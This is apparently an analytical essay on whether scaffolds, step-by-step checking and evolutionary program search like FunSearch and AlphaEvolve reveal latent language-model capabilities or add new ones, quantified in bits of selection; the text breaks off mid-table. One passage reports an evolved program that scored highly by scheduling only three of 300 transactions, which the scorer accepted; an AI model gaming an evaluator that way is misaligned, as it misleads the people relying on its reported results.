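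The amount of selection is the same in both cases. Selecting a correct step, which has probability 0.3, takes log₂(1/0.3), or 1.74 bits, so selecting five takes 8.7 bits. The saving comes entirely from selecting earlier.

| Steps in the chain | Selection bits | Steps written, checking only the end | Steps written, checking each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.7 | 2,058 | 17 |
| 10 | 17.4 | 1.7 million | 33 |
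| 20 | 34.7 | 570 billion | 67 |

In the last row, 67 attempts with step-by-step checking achieve more selection than picking the best of a million complete samples, because the 20-bit limit applies to a single selection and step-by-step checking selects twenty times.

Part of the explanation is that an evaluator's verdict on a complete chain is almost always "wrong", so it carries only about 0.025 bits of information on average. A verdict on a single step is much less predictable and carries about 0.88 bits. Checking only the end also discards correct steps, such as the four in a five-step chain with one mistake.

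Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, makes the second point with a parable about two watchmakers, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. When the telephone interrupts Tempus, his unfinished watch falls apart and he starts again. Hora builds stable sub-assemblies of ten parts, so he loses only the one in his hands. If each part carries a 1% risk of interruption, Simon estimates that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. (Simon charges each of Hora's attempts five parts of work, although most of them run to the full ten. Correcting this gives about 2,000.)

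Simon concludes that the time needed to evolve a complex form depends heavily on which stable intermediate forms are available. Similarly, checking a language model's steps works if the task has steps that are right or wrong by themselves, and many tasks don't. For example, a step in a proof can be valid without helping to complete the proof.

### Cumulative selection and its hidden target

The biologist Richard Dawkins gave the best-known demonstration of repeated selection in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), where the task is to produce the phrase METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL by random typing. The phrase has 28 positions, each filled by one of 27 characters (26 letters and a space), so there are 27²⁸ possible strings, or about 10⁴⁰. Selecting the phrase from among them takes 28 × log₂27, or about 133 bits. The best of a million random strings would usually match it in only eight places.

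Dawkins's program starts with a random string and copies it many times, with occasional random errors. It keeps the copy that most resembles the phrase and repeats the process with that copy. In the run Dawkins printed, it reached the phrase in generation 43. A simpler version, which redraws each position until it is right and then leaves it alone, needs about 27 draws per position, or 756 in total.

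Dawkins pointed out that the program is seriously flawed as an analogy for evolution, because its evaluator already contains the phrase, whereas evolution has no distant target.

Dawkins's random typing shows that a frozen generator can write an entire output without contributing any of the skill. The typing is UNIFORM with a vocabulary of 27 tokens. It wrote every character of the final string and did not change during the search, yet all 133 bits came from the phrase stored in the evaluator. If the evaluator stored a working computer program instead, the same random typing would produce that program, and nobody would conclude that random typing had a latent ability to code.

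### Where the information comes from

How much of a success comes from the weights therefore depends on the evaluator. At one extreme, the evaluator stores the solution, as Dawkins's program and an answer key do. The information then comes from the evaluator, but only as fast as its verdicts reveal it. An AIME answer is one of 1,000 possibilities, or about 10 bits, and a random guesser who checks them all against the key gets all of those bits from the key. A model that may check only four guesses gets at most 2 bits of selection from the key. If it succeeds far more often than four random guesses would, the rest of the information must have come from its weights or its prompt.

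Other evaluators can check a solution without storing one. Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, describe such searches as generating candidates and testing each with a procedure that always gives a definite answer. One of their examples is to colour the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 with two colours so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. A program can check a colouring just by running through the triples. But there are about 10²³⁵⁵ colourings, so blind guessing is hopeless and the candidates have to come from a better source.

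When the generator is a language model, the outputs an evaluator selects come mostly from the weights. But a generator doesn't need learned weights, as another of Dean and Naibo's examples shows. In the 1990s, William McCune used a program called EQP to settle a question in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. A human mathematician had already reduced the question to a form that EQP could handle. EQP applied general rules of logic to the axioms, tried about 2.6 million rewritings in eight days, and found a derivation 13 lines long. The answer already followed from the axioms, and EQP did the computation needed to find it.

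When a proof checker accepts a model's output, how much the checker added by selecting depends on how many verdicts were used to get there. GPT-6 Astra proved Erdős problem 548 in one attempt out of three, which is about 1.6 bits of selection between attempts. A search that needed a billion attempts would have used about 30 bits. If the agent can run the checker while it works, the verdicts within an attempt count too.

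Evaluators of this kind can also be wrong in practice. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues tested their scorer for software patches on 50 patches known to be correct, and at first it rejected 23 of them. A scorer with that fault makes a model look incapable of work it has done correctly.

A third kind of evaluator scores partial progress, which makes step-by-step selection possible. Its information may come from a stored target, as in Dawkins's weasel program, or from the environment. Dawkins later described other people's simulations of evolving spider webs, in which a web's score depended on how many flies it caught. No ideal web was stored, and the information about what makes a good web came from how the simulated flies moved. FunSearch's evaluator similarly runs each candidate program and scores what it produces.

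Software tests mix information from the evaluator and the environment. If a test checks for 366 days between two dates, a person wrote that number, so it came from the evaluator. If a program crashes because the computer has an old version of a library, that information came from the environment.

Partial scores can mislead, however. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues counted a bug as fixed when at least 60% of its tests passed, and by that standard Claude Sonnet fixed 85% to 89% of the bugs. When they required every test to pass, it fixed 71% to 75%. A search can also get stuck if it accepts only improvements, because reaching the best solution may require going through worse ones first.

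The remaining option is for the model to judge its own outputs, so that all the information comes from the weights and the prompt. This can still help, because recognising a right answer is often easier than producing one, but errors in judging limit the gain. Suppose the model gets each step of a five-step chain right 30% of the time, and as a judge accepts 90% of correct work and 10% of incorrect work. If it judges only complete chains, just 2% of the chains it accepts are correct, because wrong chains are so much more common. If it judges each step, 79% of the steps it accepts are correct, and the finished chain is correct about 32% of the time.

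This calculation assumes that judging errors are independent. If the model makes the same mistake in judging that it made in writing, it will approve its own errors every time. I know of no clean measurement of this for step-by-step self-judging, but a related result from Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues is discouraging. They ran 30 agents on each task, all using Claude models, and the majority failed on 23 of 55 tasks. Every round included at least one task that all 30 runs failed. Voting removes mistakes that differ between voters but not the ones they share. Agents built on models from different companies might share fewer mistakes, but they didn't test that.

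### Picking outputs or changing what the model samples

People who think scaffolding only elicits existing capabilities can argue that a filter writes nothing, so the model must have written whatever the filter returns and therefore already had the capability.

The first inference is sound for the best of k samples. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues prove a version of it, showing that picking the best answer from several agents has the same ceiling as the best single agent. They had expected selection to do better, until a check in Lean found a counterexample. But they define an agent's ceiling as the quality of the best output it can reach. If an output counts as reachable whenever its probability is above zero, UNIFORM has the same ceiling as the best model, so the theorem is informative only once someone sets a budget.

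The second inference, from "the model wrote it" to "the model could already do it", fails for the weasel unless we include the number of tries. If a model usually succeeds within k tries, its success probability can't be far below 1/k, so it's fair to say that it could already do the task about once in k attempts. Succeeding once in four attempts is a real ability, but random typing can succeed once in 10⁴⁰.

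Step-by-step checking is a better test of the argument that selection only picks among possible outputs, because the model may never write the whole chain in one go. In the toy example, it yields no correct chain that checking only the finished chain could not. As long as the model's chance of a correct next step is 0.3 after every correct beginning, both methods also return the correct chains in the same relative proportions. The argument is therefore right about which chains can appear, but the methods differ in how many steps the model must attempt. For a twenty-step chain, the expected number is about 67 with step-by-step checking and 570 billion with checking only at the end. Someone who says that the model could already write the twenty-step chain must therefore mean "could" in a sense that ignores the number of attempts.

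The opposing view is that a scaffold does more than filter outputs. It puts error messages and earlier attempts into later prompts, which changes the distribution the model samples from. On this view, the original prompt would practically never have produced the later outputs, so the capability is new.

Feedback changes the distribution of a model's outputs, because the model computes its scores from the whole prompt. Even plain step-checking does this, since each accepted step becomes part of the text that the model continues. Whether the new outputs were out of reach before depends on how much information the feedback carried. As with a hint, r bits of feedback reduce the number of tries needed by at most a factor of 2ʳ, because a scaffold could guess the message instead. If the feedback is a single bit, such as which of two date formats a file uses, guessing it at most doubles the number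 of tries. If an error message reveals that the program must open a file whose name is ten random letters, guessing the name multiplies the number of tries by 26¹⁰, or about 10¹⁴, so without the message the model would in practice never have written that program.

*One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (dr s, 2023) argues that a single observed bit can unlock "arbitrarily many" bits of optimisation. This seems to contradict the bound, but it uses a different baseline. Suppose a model has memorised two 200-token programs, one for each date format. Learning which format is needed is worth thousands of bits compared with typing random tokens, but only one bit compared with choosing between the two programs by coin toss. The thousands of bits were already in the weights, so the coin toss is the better comparison for questions about latent capability.

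Even when feedback makes an output possible for the first time, that does not by itself show that the system or the model has gained a capability. In the file-name example, the environment supplied the name, but the model could already read an error message and correct a program accordingly. It is sensible to credit the weights with how the model uses the message and the environment with the information in it. A defender of the strong reading can say that the model already had the ability to produce any output that follows feedback, since frozen weights fix how it will respond to every possible prompt. But this is reachability under some prompt again, and it would credit the model with anything that a message happened to contain.

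There is little direct evidence on how much feedback changes real outputs. When Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found no detectable difference between rounds with and without feedback, their test had only an 11% chance of detecting a difference of the size they observed. They estimate that a reliable test would need seven to nine times as many tasks. They also propose, but have not run, a better experiment that would keep the model fixed and add abilities to the scaffold one at a time, such as running tests, searching the code, and writing tools that later rounds can reuse. The share of tasks solved within many tries would level off higher if an addition let the system solve new tasks, and at the same height as before if it only made success quicker. A curve that seems to have levelled off might still be rising slowly, so the result would hold only up to the number of tries sampled.

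## FunSearch as new capability or as elicitation

In December 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities published new mathematical results that they had found by using feedback to steer a frozen language model. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, by Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, describes FunSearch, an evolutionary search that repeatedly asked the model for short programs, scored each one, and put good ones into later prompts. Nobody had trained the model on the problems it was given. People who think scaffolds only elicit capabilities and people who think scaffolds create them can both cite these results as support.

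### The cap set problem

In the cap set problem, a vector of dimension n is a list of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2. Three different vectors form a line if, at every position, their digits are either all the same or all different. For example, 01, 11 and 21 form a line because their first digits all differ and their second digits all match. A cap set is a collection of vectors that contains no line, and the problem is to find the largest cap set in each dimension.

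In the card game SET, each card has four features with three possible values, so a card can be written as a vector of four digits. A cap set is a group of cards that contains no winning triple, and the largest has 20 of the 81 cards.

It is easy to make a cap set of 2ⁿ vectors by taking every vector that contains only 0s and 1s. These contain no line, because every line has a position where its three vectors have different digits, so one of them must contain a 2. Finding the largest cap set is much harder. Mathematicians know the largest possible size only up to dimension 6, where it is 112. Dimension 8 has 6,561 vectors and about 10¹⁹⁷⁵ possible sets of them. Before FunSearch, the largest known cap set in that dimension had 496 vectors.

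Mathematicians also want to know how fast the largest size grows with the dimension n. For large n it is roughly Cⁿ for some constant C, and by 2022 they had shown that C lies between 2.2180 and 2.756.

### How FunSearch worked

The researchers wrote a program skeleton and an evaluator by hand. The skeleton scores every vector with a piece of code called the priority function and sorts the vectors from highest to lowest score. It then adds each vector in turn to the collection unless it would complete a line with two vectors already there. The result is always a valid cap set, however bad the priority function is. The evaluator counts the vectors in the set.

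FunSearch changed only the priority function, which at first gave every vector a score of 0. If the skeleton takes tied vectors in dictionary order or its reverse, this initial function produces 256 vectors in dimension 8, the same number as the easy construction. A better priority function improves on this by changing the order in which the skeleton takes the vectors.

FunSearch used Codey, a version of Google's PaLM 2 with further training on computer code. Each prompt began with the description "Finds large cap sets", followed by two earlier priority functions in order of score and the first line of a third, labeled in a comment as an improved version of the second. Codey wrote the rest of the third function. The prompt also had a comment explaining that the function returns the priority for adding a vector to the cap set, but it did not include the skeleton or the numerical scores.

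The evaluator ran each new function inside the skeleton. FunSearch discarded functions that crashed, took too long or gave invalid output, and stored the rest with their scores in a database. It used this database to build later prompts.

To avoid getting stuck, FunSearch kept several separate populations, called islands. Both functions in a prompt came from the same island. Every four hours, FunSearch emptied the half of the islands whose best functions scored lowest and restarted each one with a copy of the best function from a surviving island.

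Within an island, FunSearch grouped functions with identical scores and chose a group by softmax, using the scores as logits. The temperature fell as the island filled up and periodically jumped back up. If the temperature were 20, a group scoring 448 would be about 11 times as likely to be chosen as one scoring 400. At 5, it would be about 15,000 times as likely. Within a group, FunSearch was more likely to choose shorter functions.

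### What the search found

In dimensions 3 to 7, FunSearch matched the largest known cap sets. In dimension 8, it found one with 512 vectors, 16 more than the previous record. Only 4 of 140 runs produced a set that large, so at that rate it takes about 24 runs to have an even chance of finding one. The researchers estimate that their results took on the order of a million samples.

The winning priority function is about 30 lines long and looks like a collection of rules of thumb, such as multiplying a vector's score by 1.5 if the digits at certain mirrored positions match. By simplifying it, the researchers found a direct description of the set as four groups of 128 vectors.

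The new set did not raise the lower limit on C, since the eighth root of 512 is about 2.181, below the existing limit of 2.2180. To raise it, the researchers searched for admissible sets, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones. A full admissible set I(n, w) contains vectors of length n with exactly w nonzero digits, one vector for each way of placing them, and every three vectors must satisfy a further condition. I(12, 7) therefore has 792 vectors. FunSearch found it in three of five runs, and this set raised the limit to 2.2184.

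The larger gains depended on researchers reading the function for I(12, 7) and noticing that it treated the 12 positions as four groups of three. They then checked that the set stays the same when the digits within any one group rotate. Fewer than 1% of all full I(12, 7) sets have this symmetry, but all three that FunSearch found do.

The researchers then restricted the search to symmetric sets, which left far fewer possibilities. FunSearch found I(15, 10), a set of 3,003 vectors that it had not found without this restriction, and a partial set of 237,984 vectors of length 24. These raised the lower bound on C to 2.2194 and then 2.2202.

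### What happened without each part

The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* reports how the search for I(15, 10) went when the researchers removed or replaced parts of the system. They ran each version five times, and every version had the symmetry built in.

| Version | Runs that found the full set |
|---|---|
| Full system with Codey | 2 of 5 |
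| One earlier function in each prompt, not two | 1 of 5 |
| One island | 0 of 5 |
| No evolution, only the starting prompt | 0 of 5 |
| No priority function: the evolved code lists the vectors in order | 0 of 5 |
| StarCoder, an open model for code, in place of Codey | 0 of 5 |
| Random edits in place of a language model | 0 of 5 |

The version without evolution bears most directly on what was latent. It had the same skeleton and evaluator, but it sampled every function from the starting prompt and kept the best, so Codey never saw its earlier successes. The chart of these runs extends to 2.5 million functions per run. If all five runs went that far, they produced 12.5 million functions without a full set. By the rule of three, Codey's probability of success per function under the starting prompt was then below about 2.4 in 10 million.

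That result is not decisive, because the full system succeeded only twice in roughly 12 million functions, a rate of about 1.7 in 10 million, which is also below the bound. Five failures in five runs are compatible with a success rate of up to 45% per run, and the full system's rate was 40%. If evolution made no difference, both successes would fall in the full system's five runs by chance about 22% of the time.

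The sizes of the sets are better evidence. The full system's largest sets were bigger on average than those of any reduced version, and the researchers identify evolution and the skeleton as particularly critical.

In *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, a critical review of FunSearch, Davis (2024) gives figures, obtained from one of the researchers, for the best run. The starting function produced a set 1,161 vectors short of the full 3,003. The best set was 468 short after 840 calls to the model, 75 short after 88,548 calls, and complete after 1,732,100 calls. The last 75 vectors thus took about 95% of the calls.

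Random edits needed more than a million functions to come within 800 of the full set, and none of those runs came closer than 240 even after more than 50 million. The researchers had tuned the random edits to make some of FunSearch's best functions possible, so this was not a deliberately weak baseline. They were still surprised at how well the random edits did, and took this as a sign of how much the skeleton and the evolution contribute.

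### Writing a program and producing its output

Codey wrote a priority function rather than the cap set itself, and a computer ran that function inside the skeleton to produce the set.

Writing out a set is a very different task from writing a function that generates it. The 512-vector cap set takes 4,096 digits to write out. The partial admissible set takes about 5.7 million, far more than any model of the time could write in one output, although the function that generates it has only a few lines. Running the function is also a lot of work. In dimension 8, the skeleton has to score and sort 6,561 vectors and test each one against those already chosen, which takes up to about 3 million checks in a simple implementation.

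If the capability in question is producing the set, it was not latent in Codey in any useful sense, because Codey could not have done the calculation that the computer did. But this is a strange standard for judging a writer of programs. The engineers who built the chess computer Deep Blue contributed to its victory over Garry Kasparov even though they could not have beaten him themselves.

The ability to write the function is a more reasonable candidate, but it makes sense only in relation to a skeleton. Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2025) built a version of FunSearch for working mathematicians and point out in *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* that no priority function is good or bad by itself.

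Another FunSearch experiment chose points on a grid so that no three formed an isosceles triangle. When the skeleton added points in order of priority, the evolved functions beat a random order. When the skeleton instead started with a full grid and removed points to reach the same kind of set, the evolved functions did worse on average than removing points at random.

The relevant ability is therefore writing a function that sets a record when this particular skeleton runs it. People wrote the skeleton and never gave it to Codey.

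FunSearch's other main application was online bin packing, in which software has to put each arriving item into a bin without knowing what will come next, and use as few bins as possible. FunSearch started from a standard rule called best fit, which chooses the fullest bin that still has room. On lists of 10,000 items, the evolved rules used on average 0.44% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 3.90% for best fit. All ten runs beat the standard rules, although FunSearch had evolved its rules on lists of only 5,000 items. In this application people want the program itself, so it makes little sense to ask whether the model could have produced the packing directly.

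### Applying the four criteria

If anything a model has a nonzero chance of writing counts as latent, the record function was latent in Codey, since the model could have written any function that fits in one output. This criterion is as unhelpful here as elsewhere, because UNIFORM could have written the function too. The random edits that failed after more than 50 million attempts could also have produced some of the best functions.

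If a latent capability is one the model can show within k tries from the starting prompt, then whether Codey had it depends on k. Yue and colleagues allowed a model up to 1,024 tries. Codey's success probability per try was below 2.4 in 10 million, so its chance of finding I(15, 10) in 1,024 tries was below 0.03%, and by that standard the capability was absent. At 2.5 million tries, the budget of a FunSearch run, the successes and failures don't settle whether it was present. A defender of the elicitation view could argue that 2.5 million is the fair limit, since FunSearch itself needed that many tries.

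A prompt that gets the model to produce the record function is easy to write, because it could contain the function and ask the model to copy it. FunSearch's own prompts are more interesting, and they can also lead to success, since Codey wrote the record function after a prompt containing two strong earlier functions. But the orthodox analysis also requires reliable success, and one success does not show that the same prompt would work again.

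One way to be explicit about this comes from *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), which suggests attributing capabilities to a model only over a stated set of inputs:

$$f|_A \approx g$$

This means that on the inputs in A, the model f behaves approximately like g, the function that represents the capability. If A contains only the starting prompt, Codey could not reliably write record-setting functions. If A contains the late prompts of a successful run, perhaps Codey could, but nobody could have written those prompts before the search.

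The earlier attempts to exclude prompts that give away the answer also produce conflicting results for the late prompts. Each prompt contained two functions about as long as the answer, so a limit on length relative to the solution would exclude it, but a ban on using an answer key would not, because nobody had a key. Codey had written the functions, and the evaluator's scores had determined which ones appeared in the prompts.

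The remaining criterion is whether Codey would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin test for trying by changing the input and seeing whether the output changes appropriately. A tester could replace "cap set" in the prompt with the name of a different problem. If Codey's functions stayed much the same, it was only writing functions that resembled the ones it had seen. If they changed to suit the new problem, it was probably trying to write good priority functions for cap sets, and it failed in up to 12.5 million attempts from the starting prompt. Either way, it would not count as able to write the record function reliably.

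A more modest ability is more plausibly latent. Given two priority functions, Codey could write a third that ran and was sometimes slightly better. The researchers describe the model's role similarly, as a source of suggestions that "marginally improve over existing ones".

The table gives the verdicts for both candidate capabilities.

| Criterion | Could Codey already write the record function? | Could Codey already write out the set? |
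|---|---|---|
| Any nonzero chance | Yes, as could UNIFORM | Yes, if the list fits in one output |
| Success within k tries from the starting prompt | No at 1,024 tries, undecided at 2.5 million | Almost certainly not, though nobody has tested it |
| Reliable success under some prompt | Yes, if the prompt may contain the function | Yes, if the prompt may contain a list short enough to copy |
| Reliable success if it tried | No | No |

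### Beyond the model's "nominal" capabilities

Romera-Paredes and colleagues present FunSearch as part of a line of work that combines language models with evolutionary search to surpass the models' "nominal" capabilities, but they don't define "nominal". They also argue that beating the best known results on established problems shows that the discoveries are new rather than retrieved from the model's training data.

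Nobody had described a cap set of 512 vectors in dimension 8 before FunSearch found one, so Codey could not have memorised it. But a new result doesn't show that the ability behind it was new. A pocket calculator can multiply two numbers that nobody has multiplied before, even though it could always multiply.

If "nominal" means what a model does when given an ordinary prompt, the claim is plausible, and the smaller sets found without evolution support it. But the claim is then also compatible with elicitation, as the password-locked models showed.

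The researchers could reply that the password-locked models often needed only one good demonstration, while FunSearch used scores from around a million functions, and selection built up over many generations. If the winning function had 50 generations of ancestors and choosing each one contributed 10 bits of selection, the total would be 500 bits. Picking the best of 1.7 million samples from one prompt gives at most about 21 bits. The true total may be very different, but it could easily be large enough for the search to have supplied much of what distinguishes a record function from an ordinary one.

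### Davis's objection

Davis thinks FunSearch's success shows nothing about the model's knowledge of mathematics or its ability to reason. He says the model only produces variations on a small piece of code for a genetic algorithm, a standard method of evolutionary search, without being told what problem it is working on or how the algorithm will use the code.

Davis supports this with a thought experiment in which Codey is replaced by an AI that has superhuman mathematical ability and could state the best possible priority function if asked. He argues that FunSearch would give the AI no opportunity to use that ability, because the AI would not know that the work concerned cap sets. If he is right, FunSearch is weak evidence for either side of the debate about latent capabilities, since the mathematics happened outside the model.

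The example prompt that Romera-Paredes and colleagues print contradicts part of this. It mentions cap sets twice and describes the function as setting the priority for adding a vector. A superhuman mathematician could guess the rest and write an excellent function on the first call. Davis is right that the prompt contains neither the skeleton nor the scores, and Codey may not have used the words "cap set". Rerunning the search without those words would help show whether it did.

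The comparison with random edits also shows that the model contributed something. In the best run, Codey needed 840 calls to come within 468 vectors of the full set, while random edits needed over a thousand times as many functions to come within 800 vectors. Davis, who reports these figures, calls the speed astonishing. He attributes the success to how the model's measure of similarity arranges the space of functions, which need not involve any understanding of cap sets.

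Romera-Paredes and colleagues suggest that training on human code biases the model toward the kinds of patterns people use, and that this helps explain the symmetric sets. The scaffold also contributes, because FunSearch's rule for choosing functions favours short ones, and symmetric sets tend to have shorter descriptions. Davis accepts that a bias toward short code is plausible but sees little evidence for it.

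Results from Ellenberg and colleagues lend Davis some support. They ran their version of FunSearch in dimension 8 eight times with each of seven other models. If the search drew on a model's general ability, more capable models should do better. Price, which is only a rough guide to ability, made little difference. Two of the cheapest models, Mistral's mistral-tiny and codestral-mamba, reached 448, while the best run with GPT-4o, the most expensive, reached 397.

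None of the 56 runs reached 512, even though models trained after 2023 might have seen the record function in their training data. The runs were much shorter than the original ones, so these models might still reach 512 with a larger budget. But two runs with Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 times the budget reached only 370 and 349, less than the 379 reached by the best of its eight short runs. Ellenberg and colleagues suggest that the model may be too strongly influenced by its own earlier choices, which keep reappearing in the prompts.

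None of this would necessarily carry over to searches that tell the model more about the problem, such as Google DeepMind's later AlphaEvolve.

### FunSearch as enumerative search

Dean and Naibo similarly class FunSearch, like the theorem prover EQP, as a refined form of brute force. They note that FunSearch ran its main loop millions of times, far more than a person could follow, and that nothing in the method is specific to cap sets. If they are right, FunSearch worked through a very long list of possibilities, as computers have done for decades, without bringing out a hidden talent for mathematics or creating one.

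They anticipate the objection that the model may have understood something about the problem, since the search made only about 2.5 million attempts when there are 10¹⁹⁷⁵ possible collections of vectors. They reply that Codey's training data apparently had nothing to do with cap sets and that the learning algorithm was completely general.

That reply is fairly weak. Codey was built on PaLM 2, a general language model whose training text very probably included a lot of mathematics. A general learning algorithm can also produce specific knowledge, just as the same training method teaches a model both French and chemistry.

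FunSearch also differs from plain enumeration because it uses the scores to build its next prompts, while an enumerator works through its list in an order that doesn't depend on them. FunSearch doesn't cover the whole space of programs. A short program that tries every collection of vectors would eventually find the largest cap set, but it would take too long to finish in practice, so FunSearch would discard it. Dean and Naibo suspect that FunSearch would miss simple programs of this kind.

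They could answer that they use "brute force" to cover any refined version of generating and testing, and by that definition they are correct. But the label then does little to explain where the good candidates came from.

A comparison with a standard constraint solver, which searches systematically for objects satisfying given conditions, shows how much the search method matters. Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran 1,024 copies of one in parallel for at least 50 hours each. The solver found I(9, 5) but not I(10, 6). With extra constraints that a mathematician had designed by hand, it got as far as I(11, 7), while FunSearch found I(12, 7) without them.

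Part of that advantage came from the skeleton, which builds only valid sets, and part from evolution. The random edits had both and still fell at least 240 vectors short of I(15, 10). Codey's weights therefore also contributed something, though it may have been familiarity with how people write Python rather than knowledge of cap sets.

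## Later evolutionary searches and self-written scaffolds

FunSearch did not show how much of its record came from Codey's weights, from evolution, or from the number of samples. Later systems use stronger models and need far fewer samples, and some also produce something reusable, such as a better scaffold or a page of written advice. Their gains could come from the model, the search procedure, the budget, or the reusable artefacts, and most published comparisons change more than one of these factors at once.

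### AlphaEvolve and programs that search

Like FunSearch, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve prompts a language model to edit programs and keeps the ones that score well. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applies it to 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. The table is based on the paper's comparison of the two systems.

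| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | One Python function, up to 10–20 lines | A whole file in any language, up to hundreds of lines |
| Samples from the model | Millions | Thousands |
| Time to score one program | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors |
| What the prompt contains | Earlier solutions only | Detailed context and feedback |
| Benefit from a larger model | None | Yes |

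For most problems, AlphaEvolve ran in "search mode", where each evolving program searches for a mathematical object instead of building one directly. The program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to find the best object it can, and it receives that object's score. A thousand such programs use about 28 hours of computing. If each tries a million constructions, the run examines a billion constructions with a thousand calls to the model.

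A new program also starts from the best construction found so far. Programs that search broadly tend to win early in a run, while later winners make fine adjustments to an already good construction. The last program in the chain might therefore find nothing remarkable if run from scratch. FunSearch's record function, by contrast, rebuilds the whole cap set each time it runs inside the skeleton. If we ask whether the model could already write the program that set the record, there may be no single such program in search mode, because the record also depends on the stored construction.

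AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of the 67 problems and improved on it in several. It also has a "generalizer mode", in which a program has to solve a problem for every size n. On a problem about finite-field Kakeya sets (sets that contain a line in every direction), it found a general construction. Another Google system, Deep Think, then proved the construction correct, and a third, AlphaProof, wrote the proof in Lean.

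AlphaEvolve failed to reach the best known construction on some problems. Georgiev and colleagues say it works best when the score rises smoothly, so that small improvements lead towards the answer, and sometimes struggles otherwise. They also think experts using traditional methods could probably have matched some of its improvements.

Their comparison of models gives some evidence about what the weights contribute. On an inequality about how a function overlaps with a reversed and shifted copy of itself, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as one that cost 15 to 30 times as much per token. The cheapest way to beat the published bound was to run the cheap model many times, for a few dollars. On a harder problem about Nikodym sets, the cheap model never reached the most elaborate constructions. The search procedure was the same, so the better model's weights seem to have contributed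 something that extra calls did not replace, at least within the budgets they tried.

These tests varied the model and the number of parallel processes. They did not compare evolution with sampling many search programs from the starting prompt, so they don't show how much evolution added.

### Plain search at equal cost

Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) compared 30 search strategies in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*. They split OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, and the search rules of another system, TTT-Discover, into components, then added the components back one at a time. They tested every strategy on 12 model-problem pairs, combining four models of 3 to 120 billion parameters with three mathematical problems. Every strategy got the same number of model outputs on each pair, and the whole study used more than 3.1 million outputs.

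In their simple baseline, the model writes several variants of the best program so far, the evaluator scores them, and the best program overall becomes the parent for the next round. The baseline has no islands, no archive of diverse programs and no extra examples in the prompt.

No strategy was reliably better than the baseline. The strongest one modified the baseline to pick a random earlier program as the parent 20% of the time. Gupta and colleagues estimated a 91% chance that its best result from five runs would beat the baseline's on at least 7 of the 12 pairs. Its p-value was 0.023, but they tested 30 strategies. If none of them were really better, and the tests were independent, there would be about an even chance that at least one p-value came out that low. After correction, the p-value was 0.678. The complete OpenEvolve recipe came last, with an estimated 3% chance of beating the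 baseline on at least 7 pairs.

With five runs per strategy, the study could easily have missed modest advantages. Some strategies did well on particular pairs of model and problem, and when Gupta and colleagues started many strategies and dropped those with weak early scores, the average result was 85.75%, compared with 84.35% for the baseline. This supports choosing a search strategy to suit the model and the problem.

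The study shows that elaborate forms of evolution add little to a simple one. But the simple baseline still feeds the evaluator's verdicts back into the prompt, so the study leaves open whether the model could have produced the same programs without feedback.

Oved, Pony and colleagues at IBM have compared evolutionary search with independent sampling. In *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), they had already found that the ranking of three evolutionary strategies changed with the budget and with how they split it between more runs and longer ones. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026), they then counted the tokens used in 600 of these runs, which used GPT-5-mini on five tasks. An evolutionary prompt contains the current program and some earlier ones, so each new program takes 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for a program sampled from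 the task description alone. Comparing the two methods at equal numbers of programs therefore gives evolution about six times the token budget.

With the same number of tokens, evolution beat independent sampling by 5% or less on 12 of the 15 combinations of strategy and task. It won by 23% to 28% on the other three, which were all on the Heilbronn problem. That problem asks for points placed so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

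When Oved and colleagues reran the winning programs, one apparent gain from evolutionary search nearly disappeared. On a task about scheduling 300 database transactions, the best evolved program scored five times as high as the best sampled one, but it had scheduled only three transactions and the scorer had accepted the result. After they excluded such programs, the advantage fell to 2%. Evolutionary search makes this problem worse because it copies whatever scores well. In one run, the 69 best distinct programs all used the same trick.

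There are two reasons not to dismiss evolution. The comparison stopped at the budget where the sampled programs ran out, and at that point evolution was still improving while sampling had nearly stopped improving. Small percentage gains can also matter a great deal near an optimum. In circle packing, another of the tasks, records change in the third decimal place, so a 1% advantage could cover all the improvement a mathematician cares about.

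*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) shows a clearer benefit from evolution, in writing programs that divide a mobile network's capacity between services. With 64 programs per run, evolution kept finding better ones, while repeated prompting gained little after the first few. The comparison is by number of programs rather than tokens, which favours evolution, but a larger budget might not have helped repeated prompting much if it had already stalled.

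The implications for latent capability depend on which plain search did well. Independent sampling prompts the model with only the task description, so when it matches evolution, the model could already produce a comparable program within k tries, where k is 8,000, the number of samples per task. Picking the best sample with the evaluator adds at most 13 bits. This is fairly good evidence for elicitation on four of the five tasks in the IBM study.

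The results on the Heilbronn problem suggest the opposite. The last doubling of the sample count improved the best score by 1.37%. If every further doubling helped as much, sampling would need about 15 more of them, or about 300 million samples, to close the 23% gap. The claim that the model could already find the better arrangement by sampling therefore assumes a budget of that size. The model may still have been able to make each improvement when shown the previous program, which is a more modest ability.

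### When the model also plans the search

In the systems described so far, people choose the search strategy and the model only writes candidates. Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDiscover*, cite the finding of Gupta and colleagues as a reason to give the model both jobs. Their system uses a coding agent that can query a database of every earlier attempt, run its own experiments, and decide what to try next. When the agent stalls, or its context grows too expensive to reread, the session ends and a new agent starts with an empty context and the same database.

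In one comparison, every system used Claude Opus 5 to speed up a program on a simulated processor. The table shows the lowest cycle count each system reached at three levels of spending on the model.

| System | $25 | $50 | $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | 1,248 | 1,213 | 1,174 |
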